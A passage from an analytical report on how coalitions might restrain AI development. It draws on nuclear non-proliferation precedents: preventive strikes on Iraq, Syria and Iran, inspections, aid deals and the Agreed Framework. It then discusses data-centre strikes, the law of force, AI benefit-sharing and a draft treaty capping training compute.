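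Ford (2005), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, counts seven years of Israeli diplomacy and covert action before the 1981 raid. Neither France nor the United States would stop the project, and Israeli leaders concluded that Washington was indifferent to it. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, describes how Israel tried to sabotage the project in spring 1979 by bombing the reactor core while it was awaiting shipment in a French port town. The explosion only damaged the core, and Iraq received its first highly enriched fuel in July 1980. Iranian jets attacked the site that September, at the start of the Iran–Iraq war, but hit only secondary buildings.

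On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace and destroyed the unfinished reactor in under 90 seconds, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin was also defence minister, which Ford thinks made the decision easier and reduced the dissent his cabinet heard. Begin then made it Israeli policy to stop hostile neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons.

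Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, recognised Iraq's claim to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors, but imposed no penalty. The United States voted for the resolution and held up deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel that summer.

A member of the suppliers' coalition had built the Osirak reactor, and Israel, which was outside the coalition, destroyed it acting alone. The coalition had considered inspections an adequate safeguard, but Israel disagreed, and the coalition could not make it accept that judgement.

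### Whether the raid gained time

Ford estimates that the raid freed Israel from an Iraqi nuclear threat for at least five to ten years. The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg claimed in 2010 that it had ended Saddam's nuclear ambitions forever. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, contrasts Goldberg's claim with Dan Reiter's 2004 conclusion that the raid had not substantially delayed Iraq's programme and might have hastened it.

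Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid, and that the raid prompted Saddam to start one in secret. Without the reactor, however, his scientists had to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult. They worked inefficiently, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability.

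The disagreement is partly about whether Osirak could have produced a bomb. Fields points out that Iraq would have had to divert the reactor's fuel or extract plutonium from it without inspectors noticing, and that France had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected this. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq later hid a large weapons programme from the same inspectors for years. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to make a bomb from French and Soviet reactor fuel that was under safeguards.

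Whether the raid helped also depends on whether Saddam would have started a weapons programme anyway. He already wanted a bomb, so he might have ordered one later in the 1980s, with a working reactor to help him. In that case the raid gained years. But if Iraq's vague effort would otherwise have stayed vague, the raid created the danger it was meant to remove. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the raid. Even Ford, who values the time gained, thinks such a strike may strengthen a government's desire for nuclear weapons. Ford also expects later strikes to gain less time because other governments have learned to disperse and harden their facilities.

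### What the 1991 war achieved

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 also bombed Iraqi nuclear sites, but it did not know where most of them were. According to the US Air Force's official survey of the air war, the target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Six weeks of air attacks therefore missed much of the programme.

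Inspectors ended Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Under the ceasefire terms, the Security Council required Iraq to disclose its nuclear weapons work and let the IAEA destroy or remove anything connected with it. Iraq resisted. Its soldiers fired into the air when inspectors photographed a convoy of enrichment equipment, and officials once held an inspection team in a car park for four days over documents it had found. But the Council kept sanctions in place and the United States threatened further attacks. Inspectors demolished the main weapons laboratory in 1992, and by early 1994 the IAEA had removed Iraq's last weapons-usable uranium. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

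The raid on Osirak destroyed one building and left Saddam free to start again elsewhere. After the Gulf War, inspectors searched his laboratories and monitored them for years, which did far more to stop him. A restraint coalition would find this hard to copy, though. Dozens of countries joined the war because Iraq had invaded a neighbour, and Saddam admitted the inspectors only after a military defeat. Fields thinks Iraq could well have had a nuclear weapons capability by the mid-to-late 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

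### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that American officials later identified as a reactor built with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined an Israeli request to bomb it, partly because American intelligence had little confidence that Syria had a wider weapons programme. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

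There is no sign that Syria built another reactor. Israel's raid is probably the clearest success for preventive attack, and several things made it easier. Syria depended on a foreign supplier and apparently had only one reactor. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, so President Assad could deny the whole affair instead of having to retaliate.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed the sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 facilities that Iran has declared. The agency assesses that the attacks affected seven where Iran had kept nuclear material, as well as a reactor under construction, and confirms that 13 were not affected. The remaining facility is an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June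 and whose exact location inspectors still do not know. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss 2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the Israeli attacks began.

Before the attacks, inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of Iran's roughly 440-kilogram stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA assesses that the stockpile would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in May 2026. The agency believes that about half of the stockpile was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has not been able to check since the attacks.

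Iran had already limited what inspectors could see before the attacks. Inspectors were checking its nuclear facilities almost daily but had not visited its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors by law. It agreed to new inspection procedures that September but cancelled the agreement in November. By February 2026 it had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, PBS reported.

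On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Satellite images show damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. Since the attack, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* describes a June memorandum between the United States and Iran that provided for IAEA supervision and for diluting the highly enriched uranium. But the truce soon collapsed, and inspectors did not return to the enrichment plants. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Two months later the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

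Official estimates of the delay differ. The American and Israeli governments claimed to have set Iran back by up to two years, a figure that Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) calls difficult to verify. According to Reuters' sources, US intelligence agencies thought before June 2025 that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards raised their estimate to nine months to a year. That estimate was unchanged after two months of war in 2026.

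These estimates measure breakout time, which is counted from when Iran decides to build a bomb. Iran may not have started building one. Hall and Schneid (2026) report that Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, wrote in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability. In her spoken testimony, she described Iran as "trying to recover" from the damage, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign of repairs at the bombed sites that October.

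Other governments' warning is the breakout time minus the time they need to notice that Iran has begun, so a longer breakout time does not necessarily give them more warning. When inspectors visited daily, they might have noticed within days, leaving governments most of the three-to-six-month breakout time to respond. The attacks added about six months to that time. If noticing now takes over six months longer, the attackers have less warning than they had in May 2025. Satellites and spies may well detect a bomb project sooner than that, but governments now depend on them much more.

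The attacks may also make future inspections harder. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to bomb it, and accuses the attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. France, Germany, Britain and the United States reject this in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), saying there is no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. They have the stronger legal case, but another government watching Iran might still decide that admitting inspectors helps an enemy choose targets. In the compliance inequality, strikes temporarily reduce b but may permanently lower p, the chance of catching a violation.

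### When strikes work

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which governments attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered it. Governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two countries had fought before, their foreign policies diverged and the government seeking the technology was highly autocratic. States that felt threatened enough would accept serious consequences. The coalition member most willing to strike is therefore likely to have its own quarrel with the target, which makes the strike look less like the enforcement of a common rule.

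Their second study, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), examined attacks besides Osirak, including Allied operations against Germany's heavy-water supply in Norway during the Second World War. They found that attacks had sometimes delayed a programme, but doubted that the conditions that made this possible would hold in Iran. Comparing the cases is difficult because governments tend to attack the programmes they fear most, and those may belong to the governments most determined to rebuild.

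The number of targets matters most when a programme can survive on any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each site. The attacker then has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a programme with one site, but 59 per cent if there are five and 12 per cent if there are twenty. If the programme needs every site, having more of them helps the attacker. With five essential sites and only a 50 per cent chance at each, the attacker has a 97 per cent chance of destroying at least one. The best target is therefore a site that the programme needs and the other side can't duplicate.

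Rebuilding time determines how often the attacker must return. If a facility takes five years to replace, two strikes a decade may be enough, but one that takes six months would require about twenty. Each strike risks retaliation, so short rebuilding times can turn occasional raids into a continuous war. An attacker that will not return gains only one delay, unless somebody uses that time to negotiate inspections or the target changes its mind about rebuilding.

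| Case | Targets the attacker knew | Obstacle to rebuilding | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | France did not replace it | None at the time; Iraq was fighting Iran |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor | Depended on North Korean help | None; Syria denied having a reactor |
| Iraq, 1991 | Two sites out of more than twenty | Inspections and sanctions | Missiles fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia |
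| Iran, 2025–26 | Main enrichment plants, but not all the uranium | Threat of further attack | Missiles, drones and restricted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz |

Iran's retaliation hurt many states that had no part in the decision to attack. Iran blocked about a fifth of the world's oil supply by restricting the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Reuters report. The IAEA (2026) also describes a drone strike on 17 May that damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates and forced the plant to use diesel generators. A coalition that wants to stay together would have reason to restrain a member eager to strike, as well as to encourage reluctant members to enforce the rules.

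It is uncertain whether the United States would repeat the attacks. In November 2026 President Trump said he would authorise them again but suggested that a decision on further strikes could wait until 2027, according to Pakistan Times' *Trump says Iran wants to end war*. JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in that month's elections. The attacks have also not obviously improved the prospects for a settlement. In July, American intelligence assessed that they were unlikely to soften Iran's terms, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

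### Data centres as targets

On 2 March 2026 Iranian drones struck an American company's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings, disrupted power and interrupted services for banks, payment platforms and consumer apps across the Gulf. Three days later American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Iranian news agencies then listed dozens more facilities in the region as suitable targets.

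The strikes show that a country can damage a large data centre even if its air force is much weaker than its enemy's. They are not evidence that an attack would stop an AI programme, because these facilities provided commercial services and a power cut is a much smaller setback than the loss of a reactor.

The largest training centres should be easy to find, since they need enormous buildings and power supplies. The model is harder to destroy. A developer can copy the model's trained parameters to another site in advance, and the researchers' knowledge would survive the loss of the building. A company can also rent computing power abroad, so the attacker might have to bomb a neutral country or one of its own partners. The Gulf strikes hit an American company's property on the territory of two other states.

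How long a country took to rebuild would depend mainly on its access to chips. A country that can buy replacements might recover within months or a few years, but one cut off from the main suppliers could take much longer. Strikes on data centres would therefore work best if the country were also denied chips, and that denial may already account for much of the restraint. The attacker would also have to strike more often, and at smaller sites, as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

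Retaliation is the main difficulty with strikes. The United States and China have the largest AI programmes and, unlike Iraq in 1981, both have nuclear weapons. A coalition with many data centres would also expose its own to attack. Strikes look more practical against a small outsider that has few chips, no nuclear weapons and no powerful protector, but such a country is also easier to stop by other means.

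### The law on preventive attack

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also defend itself against an imminent attack. They often cite Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State. After British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American territory in 1837, Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

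A preventive strike does not meet that test. Iraq could not have attacked anyone with an unfinished reactor, and Israel had spent seven years trying other ways to stop the project. Most lawyers reject a right of preventive self-defence because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, which a rival's growing capability is not. Such a right would have no clear limit. Two hostile states could each claim it against the other, giving both a reason to strike first. The attacker might also be mistaken, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. An expert panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded in 2004 that a government with good evidence for preventive action should take it to the Security Council. The IAEA's member states have also declared that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the Charter.

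Supporters of preventive self-defence answer that the Charter calls the right "inherent", so it may include an older and wider customary right. They also argue that Webster's test suits armies massing at a border better than nuclear weapons, since a government that waits until a nuclear attack is imminent may have no chance to stop it. Israel argued in 1981 that it had to bomb the reactor before it was running, because a later strike would have spread radiation over Baghdad. On this view, imminence should depend on when the attack is due, how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether there will be a later chance to prevent it. This is a serious argument, but it leaves the attacking state to judge all of those things for itself.

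Israel and the United States gave a different legal justification for their 2025 attacks. Israel argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at it in 2024, and the United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. If a conflict was already under way, they did not have to show that a nuclear attack was imminent. Critics doubt that exchanges months apart amounted to a continuing war.

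The rules on what each side may bomb during a war are separate from the rules on starting one, so a state that bombs only lawful targets may still have had no right to start the war. Hickey and colleagues explain that a data centre becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Iran claimed that the American military used the Gulf data centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Cloud companies often keep military and civilian data on the same hardware, so such claims are hard to dismiss.

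A coalition could avoid this dispute by obtaining the Security Council's authorisation, but any permanent member can veto it. When the Council discussed Iran in October 2026, Russia and China voted against even putting the subject on the agenda, as Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports. They lost because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but they could veto a resolution authorising force. A coalition also could not get round the Charter with its own treaty, such as the proposed AI agreements that would authorise force. Its members might consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but they could not consent on behalf of an outsider.

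## Offering outsiders benefits in exchange for restraint

Trade penalties, denial of supplies and attack all leave the outsider worse off. A coalition can instead offer money, technology or protection in exchange for restraint, which raises s in the compliance inequality.

### What a reward adds

A penalty works only if the coalition catches the outsider, so the outsider gains by hiding what it does. A reward can reverse this incentive if the coalition pays only governments that prove their restraint, because a government that wants the money then has a reason to let inspectors in.

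The advantage disappears if the coalition keeps paying until it finds a violation. An outsider could then cheat and still collect payments until it was caught, so it would comply only if p(s + L) ≥ (1−d)b. In the earlier example, with s = 25, p = 0.6 and L = 80, the left side falls from 73 to 63 while the right side stays at 70, so the outsider would cheat.

Rewards also give an isolated government something to lose. Sanctions take little from a state that hardly trades with the coalition, but the coalition can start paying that state yearly and later stop, which saves the coalition money. In *Side-payments*, Sælen reports the economist Michael Finus's argument that such payments strengthen a coalition's hold over recipients but weaken its hold over donors. A recipient that defects loses its future payments, while a donor that defects saves both the payments and the cost of its own restraint.

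A threat that works costs nothing to carry out, whereas the coalition must go on paying for a reward that works. Rewards also have three weaknesses that money alone cannot fix:

- The coalition may end up paying whoever threatens it most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 50 outsiders have dangerous programmes and each would stop for 20. Paying those five costs 100, but it shows the other 45 that a programme can earn them 20. Paying all 50 removes that incentive and costs 1,000.
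- The benefit an outsider most wants is often the technology itself, and nobody can take back know-how.
- A later government can cancel the payments after the outsider has dismantled its programme. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that payments will stop for good, 10 a year is worth about 100 in total, ignoring interest. At 25 per cent it is worth 40.

### The promise of peaceful nuclear technology

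Article IV of the NPT recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that are able to help others develop it, with particular attention to developing countries. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In exchange, all other parties gave up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no amount of assistance and requires no particular country to provide any. IAEA members aim to contribute roughly €100 million a year for technical cooperation, spread over about 150 countries, and much of it pays for work such as cancer treatment and crop research. That is little compensation for giving up nuclear weapons, so most parties probably had other reasons to join, such as confidence that their neighbours would not build them either. The reward also became less exclusive in 2008, when a waiver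 opened civilian nuclear trade to India, which had never joined the treaty.

The treaty's reward, civilian nuclear assistance, is also the clearest case of a coalition spreading part of the technology it wants to contain. The United States gave Iran a research reactor in 1967, and the revolutionary government that took power in 1979 inherited it along with the scientists trained to use it. Fuhrmann's finding that civilian assistance made weapons programmes more likely suggests that this was a general risk. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow similarly found that states receiving IAEA aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons.

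One reply, which also applies to Kroenig's study, is that the causation may run the other way. Miller's contrary finding about nuclear energy programmes also counts against a general effect, as does the fact that most countries that received civilian help never tried to build a bomb. These results may be compatible if the effect depends on the kind of help. A country that runs a power station on imported fuel learns much less about making bomb material than one that learns to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Russia follows this logic at Iran's Bushehr plant by supplying the fuel and taking it back after use.

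### The Multilateral Fund

The fund that brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol started with a budget of $160 million for 1991–93, which would rise to $240 million if both joined. By 2019 richer countries had contributed about $4 billion, and they later agreed on another $965 million for 2024–26. The money has supported projects in more than 140 countries.

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the controlled chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a different foam, the fund pays for the conversion but not for an expansion the owner wanted anyway. In 1999 the fund also agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production in stages. Developing countries had ended almost all CFC production and use by 2010.

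The fund would not pay to convert factory capacity installed after July 1995, which limited the incentive for firms to add capacity just to be paid for converting it. Kyoto's carbon-credit schemes had no such protection when they rewarded chemical plants for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when they make a refrigerant. Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that the credits could be worth €4.7 billion, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found that Russian plants generated far more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

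Developing countries, which receive the money, also hold seven of the 14 seats on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of both the developing and the developed countries on it. Later agreements released money in instalments as countries showed they were meeting their targets.

Even so, some firms cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a second team traced around half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. The government had little to gain from the illegal production and would have lost a lot by defending it, unlike a government hiding its own weapons programme.

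### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework to end a crisis over plutonium. North Korea was running a small reactor and a plutonium-separation plant at Yongbyon and building two larger reactors. It offered to stop both the operations and the construction in exchange for energy and better relations. The United States, South Korea and Japan formed a consortium to build two replacement power reactors, and South Korea agreed to pay about 70 per cent of the estimated $4.6 billion cost.

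| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes the Yongbyon reactor and plutonium plant | It kept the freeze, with inspectors present, until December 2002 |
| North Korea stops building two larger reactors | It stopped, and both decayed |
| North Korea accounts for its past plutonium before key reactor parts arrive | The project never got that far |
| The consortium supplies two power reactors, with a target date of 2003 | It poured the first concrete in August 2002 and never finished |
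| The United States arranges 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year | Deliveries continued until late 2002, often behind schedule |
| Both governments move towards normal relations | Washington eased some sanctions, mainly in 2000 |

The two sides carried out their commitments in stages, so neither had to rely entirely on the other's word. The new reactors would also have needed imported fuel, which suppliers could have withheld. But the agreement depended on politicians who had not signed it. Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, and many of them saw the agreement as giving in to blackmail and were reluctant to pay for the oil.

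Meanwhile, North Korea sought centrifuge technology from Khan's network, which would give it a second route to a bomb. American officials confronted it in October 2002 and later said that North Korean officials had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. The consortium stopped supplying oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

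Critics treat the secret enrichment as proof that North Korea never meant to comply. Defenders reply that the promised reactors were years late and that North Korea was hedging against American default. Both can be right, but their dispute doesn't settle whether the agreement was worth its price. For eight years North Korea separated no new plutonium at Yongbyon. It also never completed its own larger reactors, which could have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year. The coalition got the delay it paid for, but the deal also showed other governments that a threatening programme could attract billions of dollars in offers.

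### Libya, Ukraine and the value of a promise

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks, American aircraft were carrying centrifuge parts and documents to Tennessee. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

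In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, a NATO-led coalition bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a way to leave a country defenceless before attacking it. When the US national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials pointed to Gaddafi's fate.

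The United States and Britain rewarded Gaddafi's disarmament, then helped to overthrow him less than eight years later. They had delivered the economic benefits they offered and had not promised to protect him from an uprising, and Libya was far from having a bomb in 2003. But a leader who thinks of restraint as a trade for survival will care more about what happened to Gaddafi than about the terms he accepted.

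About 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had transferred the last warheads to Russia by June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

Ukraine may not have had a usable deterrent, since Moscow controlled the launch systems, and keeping the warheads could have left the new state poor and isolated. In exchange for giving them up, Ukraine received fuel for its power stations and American money for dismantling missiles. It had received both before Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, and Russia could not take them back. The assurance about its borders was worth more than the fuel and money together, but its value depended on what the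 signatories would do twenty years later. The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige Britain or the United States to defend Ukraine.

These cases and the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement make it harder to persuade outsiders to accept promises of future benefits. A coalition can make its offer more credible by providing benefits early, but it then has less to withhold if the recipient cheats. Providing benefits in stages reduces the risk to both sides but does not remove it. This works better when the outsider can also give up its programme gradually, as North Korea did and Libya did not.

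### What climate models say about the price

Sælen estimated what it would cost to build a climate coalition using only payments. In his model, 141 actors, with the EU counted as one, decide whether to spend 1 per cent of their GDP on cutting emissions. A few founders do so willingly, but every other country joins only if it gains. The founders offer to cover a country's net cost whenever its emissions cuts are worth more to them than the payment.

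The outcome depends mainly on the benefit-cost ratio, which is the climate damage a worldwide club would avoid divided by what its members would spend. The table gives the lowest ratio at which each group of founders can start a lasting club, assuming only the founders make payments.

| Founders | Lowest ratio | Share of world emissions covered | Payments per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, US and EU | 1.9 | 84% | $105 billion |
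| US and EU | 2.1 | 83% | $126 billion |
| US | 2.8 | 62% | $54 billion |
| EU | 2.9 | 63% | $69 billion |

One or two large emitters can start a growing club if global benefits are at least about three times the costs. If new members help to pay later ones, the United States can start a club alone when benefits are only 2.4 times the costs, and that club covers 86 per cent of emissions.

This is possible because a few large economies gain enough from other countries' cuts to pay for them, while many small ones gain too little to act alone. If all 141 actors were equal, the lowest workable ratio for the founding groups considered would be 34 rather than 1.8.

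The model assumes that everyone keeps their promises, that emissions do not shift to outsiders, and that recipients accept a payment that just covers their costs. The founders would also have to pay governments such as Russia and Iran. Rich countries are expensive to recruit. With a ratio of 2, Japan would want $48 billion a year, more than the three largest emitters would pay. That is discouraging for AI because the outsiders most able to build dangerous systems tend to be rich or powerful.

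Offers of benefits may also work less well in practice than in theory. *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Bosetti and colleagues, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment on a similar problem, in which one player's preferred action may harm the others. In theory, side payments should have solved the problem, but they had only a modest effect, especially among many players. A treaty framework did somewhat better than separate bargains. *The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) cites reviews that found actual climate clubs to be little more than forums for discussion.

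### What an AI coalition could share

Proposals to share AI's benefits often start from the nuclear example. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Klein and Patrick, who consider the NPT's conditional access as a model for AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology.

Under O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a group that most states could join. Members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk ones. Recipients of the benefits could choose from subsidised access to advanced models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Because the core countries contribute over 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, they could cut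 an expelled member off from the supply of chips.

O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a recipient defect and keep the chips or model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. How serious this is depends on what the coalition shares:

| Benefit | Who could cut it off | Whether it spreads the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | The company running it, at once | Somewhat, through misuse or training other models on its answers |
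| Rented computing power | The cloud provider, at once | Yes, if recipients train large models on it |
| Chips in the recipient's country | Suppliers, but only by withholding replacements and support | Yes |
| A copy of the model | Nobody | Yes |
| Cash | Donors, before the next payment | Only if recipients spend it on AI |
| Shares in AI companies | The companies' home governments, by freezing or taxing dividends | Not directly |

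Access to AI over the internet is the safest benefit for the coalition to offer, but the least dependable for the recipient. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out that a country that plans around shared AI and then loses access may be worse off than if it had never had any. Conditions such as a ban on building competing models could deepen this dependence, but a restraint coalition offers the benefit in order to secure that ban.

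Sharing resources can also encourage the race it is meant to prevent. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which a lagging state receives AI technology, moves close enough to the leader to think it can win, and so joins a race it would otherwise have avoided. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the related concern that coordination becomes harder as more states acquire large amounts of computing power.

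Proposals from 2025 differ on how much to hand over. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a model that several states train together on a shared computing cluster. Users could reach it over the internet, or a licensed organisation in each state could receive its own copy, adapt it and offer access locally. Local copies would run faster and reassure members that nobody could switch the model off, but a member that defected would still have an advanced model.

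Two American think tanks treat such benefits as a way to protect the US lead. CNAS (2025) proposes offering useful AI applications so that fewer governments want their own advanced computing power, while still building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia under security safeguards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips to strike deals with states that could align with either the United States or China. Chips are probably the stronger bargaining tool, but applications fit a restraint coalition better because they meet part of the demand for AI without giving the recipient the means to train it.

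Giving outsiders money avoids most of the proliferation problem. Dennis and colleagues discuss two proposals. Under the Windfall Clause, companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any exceptionally large profits. Under the other proposal, a public fund would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. The dividends would grow as AI became more valuable, so they could compensate a country for staying out of the race. The record of foreign aid suggests that voters may resist generous transfers. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

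A reward based on AI profits also suits a denial coalition better than a restraint coalition, whose members give up some of the profits they would share when they stop developing more powerful systems. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), AI is likely to produce benefits worth sharing even if its capabilities stop advancing. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would offer members supervised computing power for safe uses.

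Much of this may reach outsiders anyway. Companies already sell AI services in most countries, and Dennis and colleagues note that people in most of the world can download free models that are close to the most advanced ones. An outsider that defied the coalition would keep this access, so it adds nothing to s. To make access a reward, members would first have to restrict what they now sell or give away. Outsiders might then see the offer as a demand that they accept restraint to regain what they had before. O'Keefe also expects competition from Chinese technology with fewer conditions attached.

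Donors could make their promises more credible by paying in advance. Sælen suggests a multilateral fund that holds donors' money and releases it when recipients meet their commitments. An AI coalition could do the same with cash or company shares, preferably held in a country that neither side controls. Access to a model that one government or company runs would be much harder to set aside in this way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks what recourse others would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke its promises. An outsider that gave up its own programme might have none, and could expect its bargaining position to worsen as the other side's AI improved.

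## Proposed coalitions to halt superintelligence

Several groups have drafted plans for a restraint coalition to stop work on superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The most detailed draft is still *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by the MIRI Technical Governance Team. It contains 15 articles and explains the reasons and precedents for each. The team accepts that governments do not yet want such an agreement.

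The November 2025 draft agreement closely follows an earlier draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The articles on force and withdrawal are nearly identical, but the two drafts differ on who is in charge. Under Article XII of the earlier draft, an executive council reviews any use of force and reports to a conference of all the parties. The November agreement drops this reporting requirement. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree.

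### What members would give up

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other training above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

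Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Companies could keep running the models they already have, and the coalition's technical body could approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

The proposed limit on training compute is lower than what developers have already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will yield more capability from each operation.

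Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s would take about 12 days. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 but are unsure about one of 1,000, so their proposal also relies on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and inspections at short notice.

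Those inspections need the consent of both Council members, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would therefore have to watch the other with its own spies and satellites. The agreement provides for this monitoring and gives both governments all the information that the technical body collects.

### How the agreement treats outsiders

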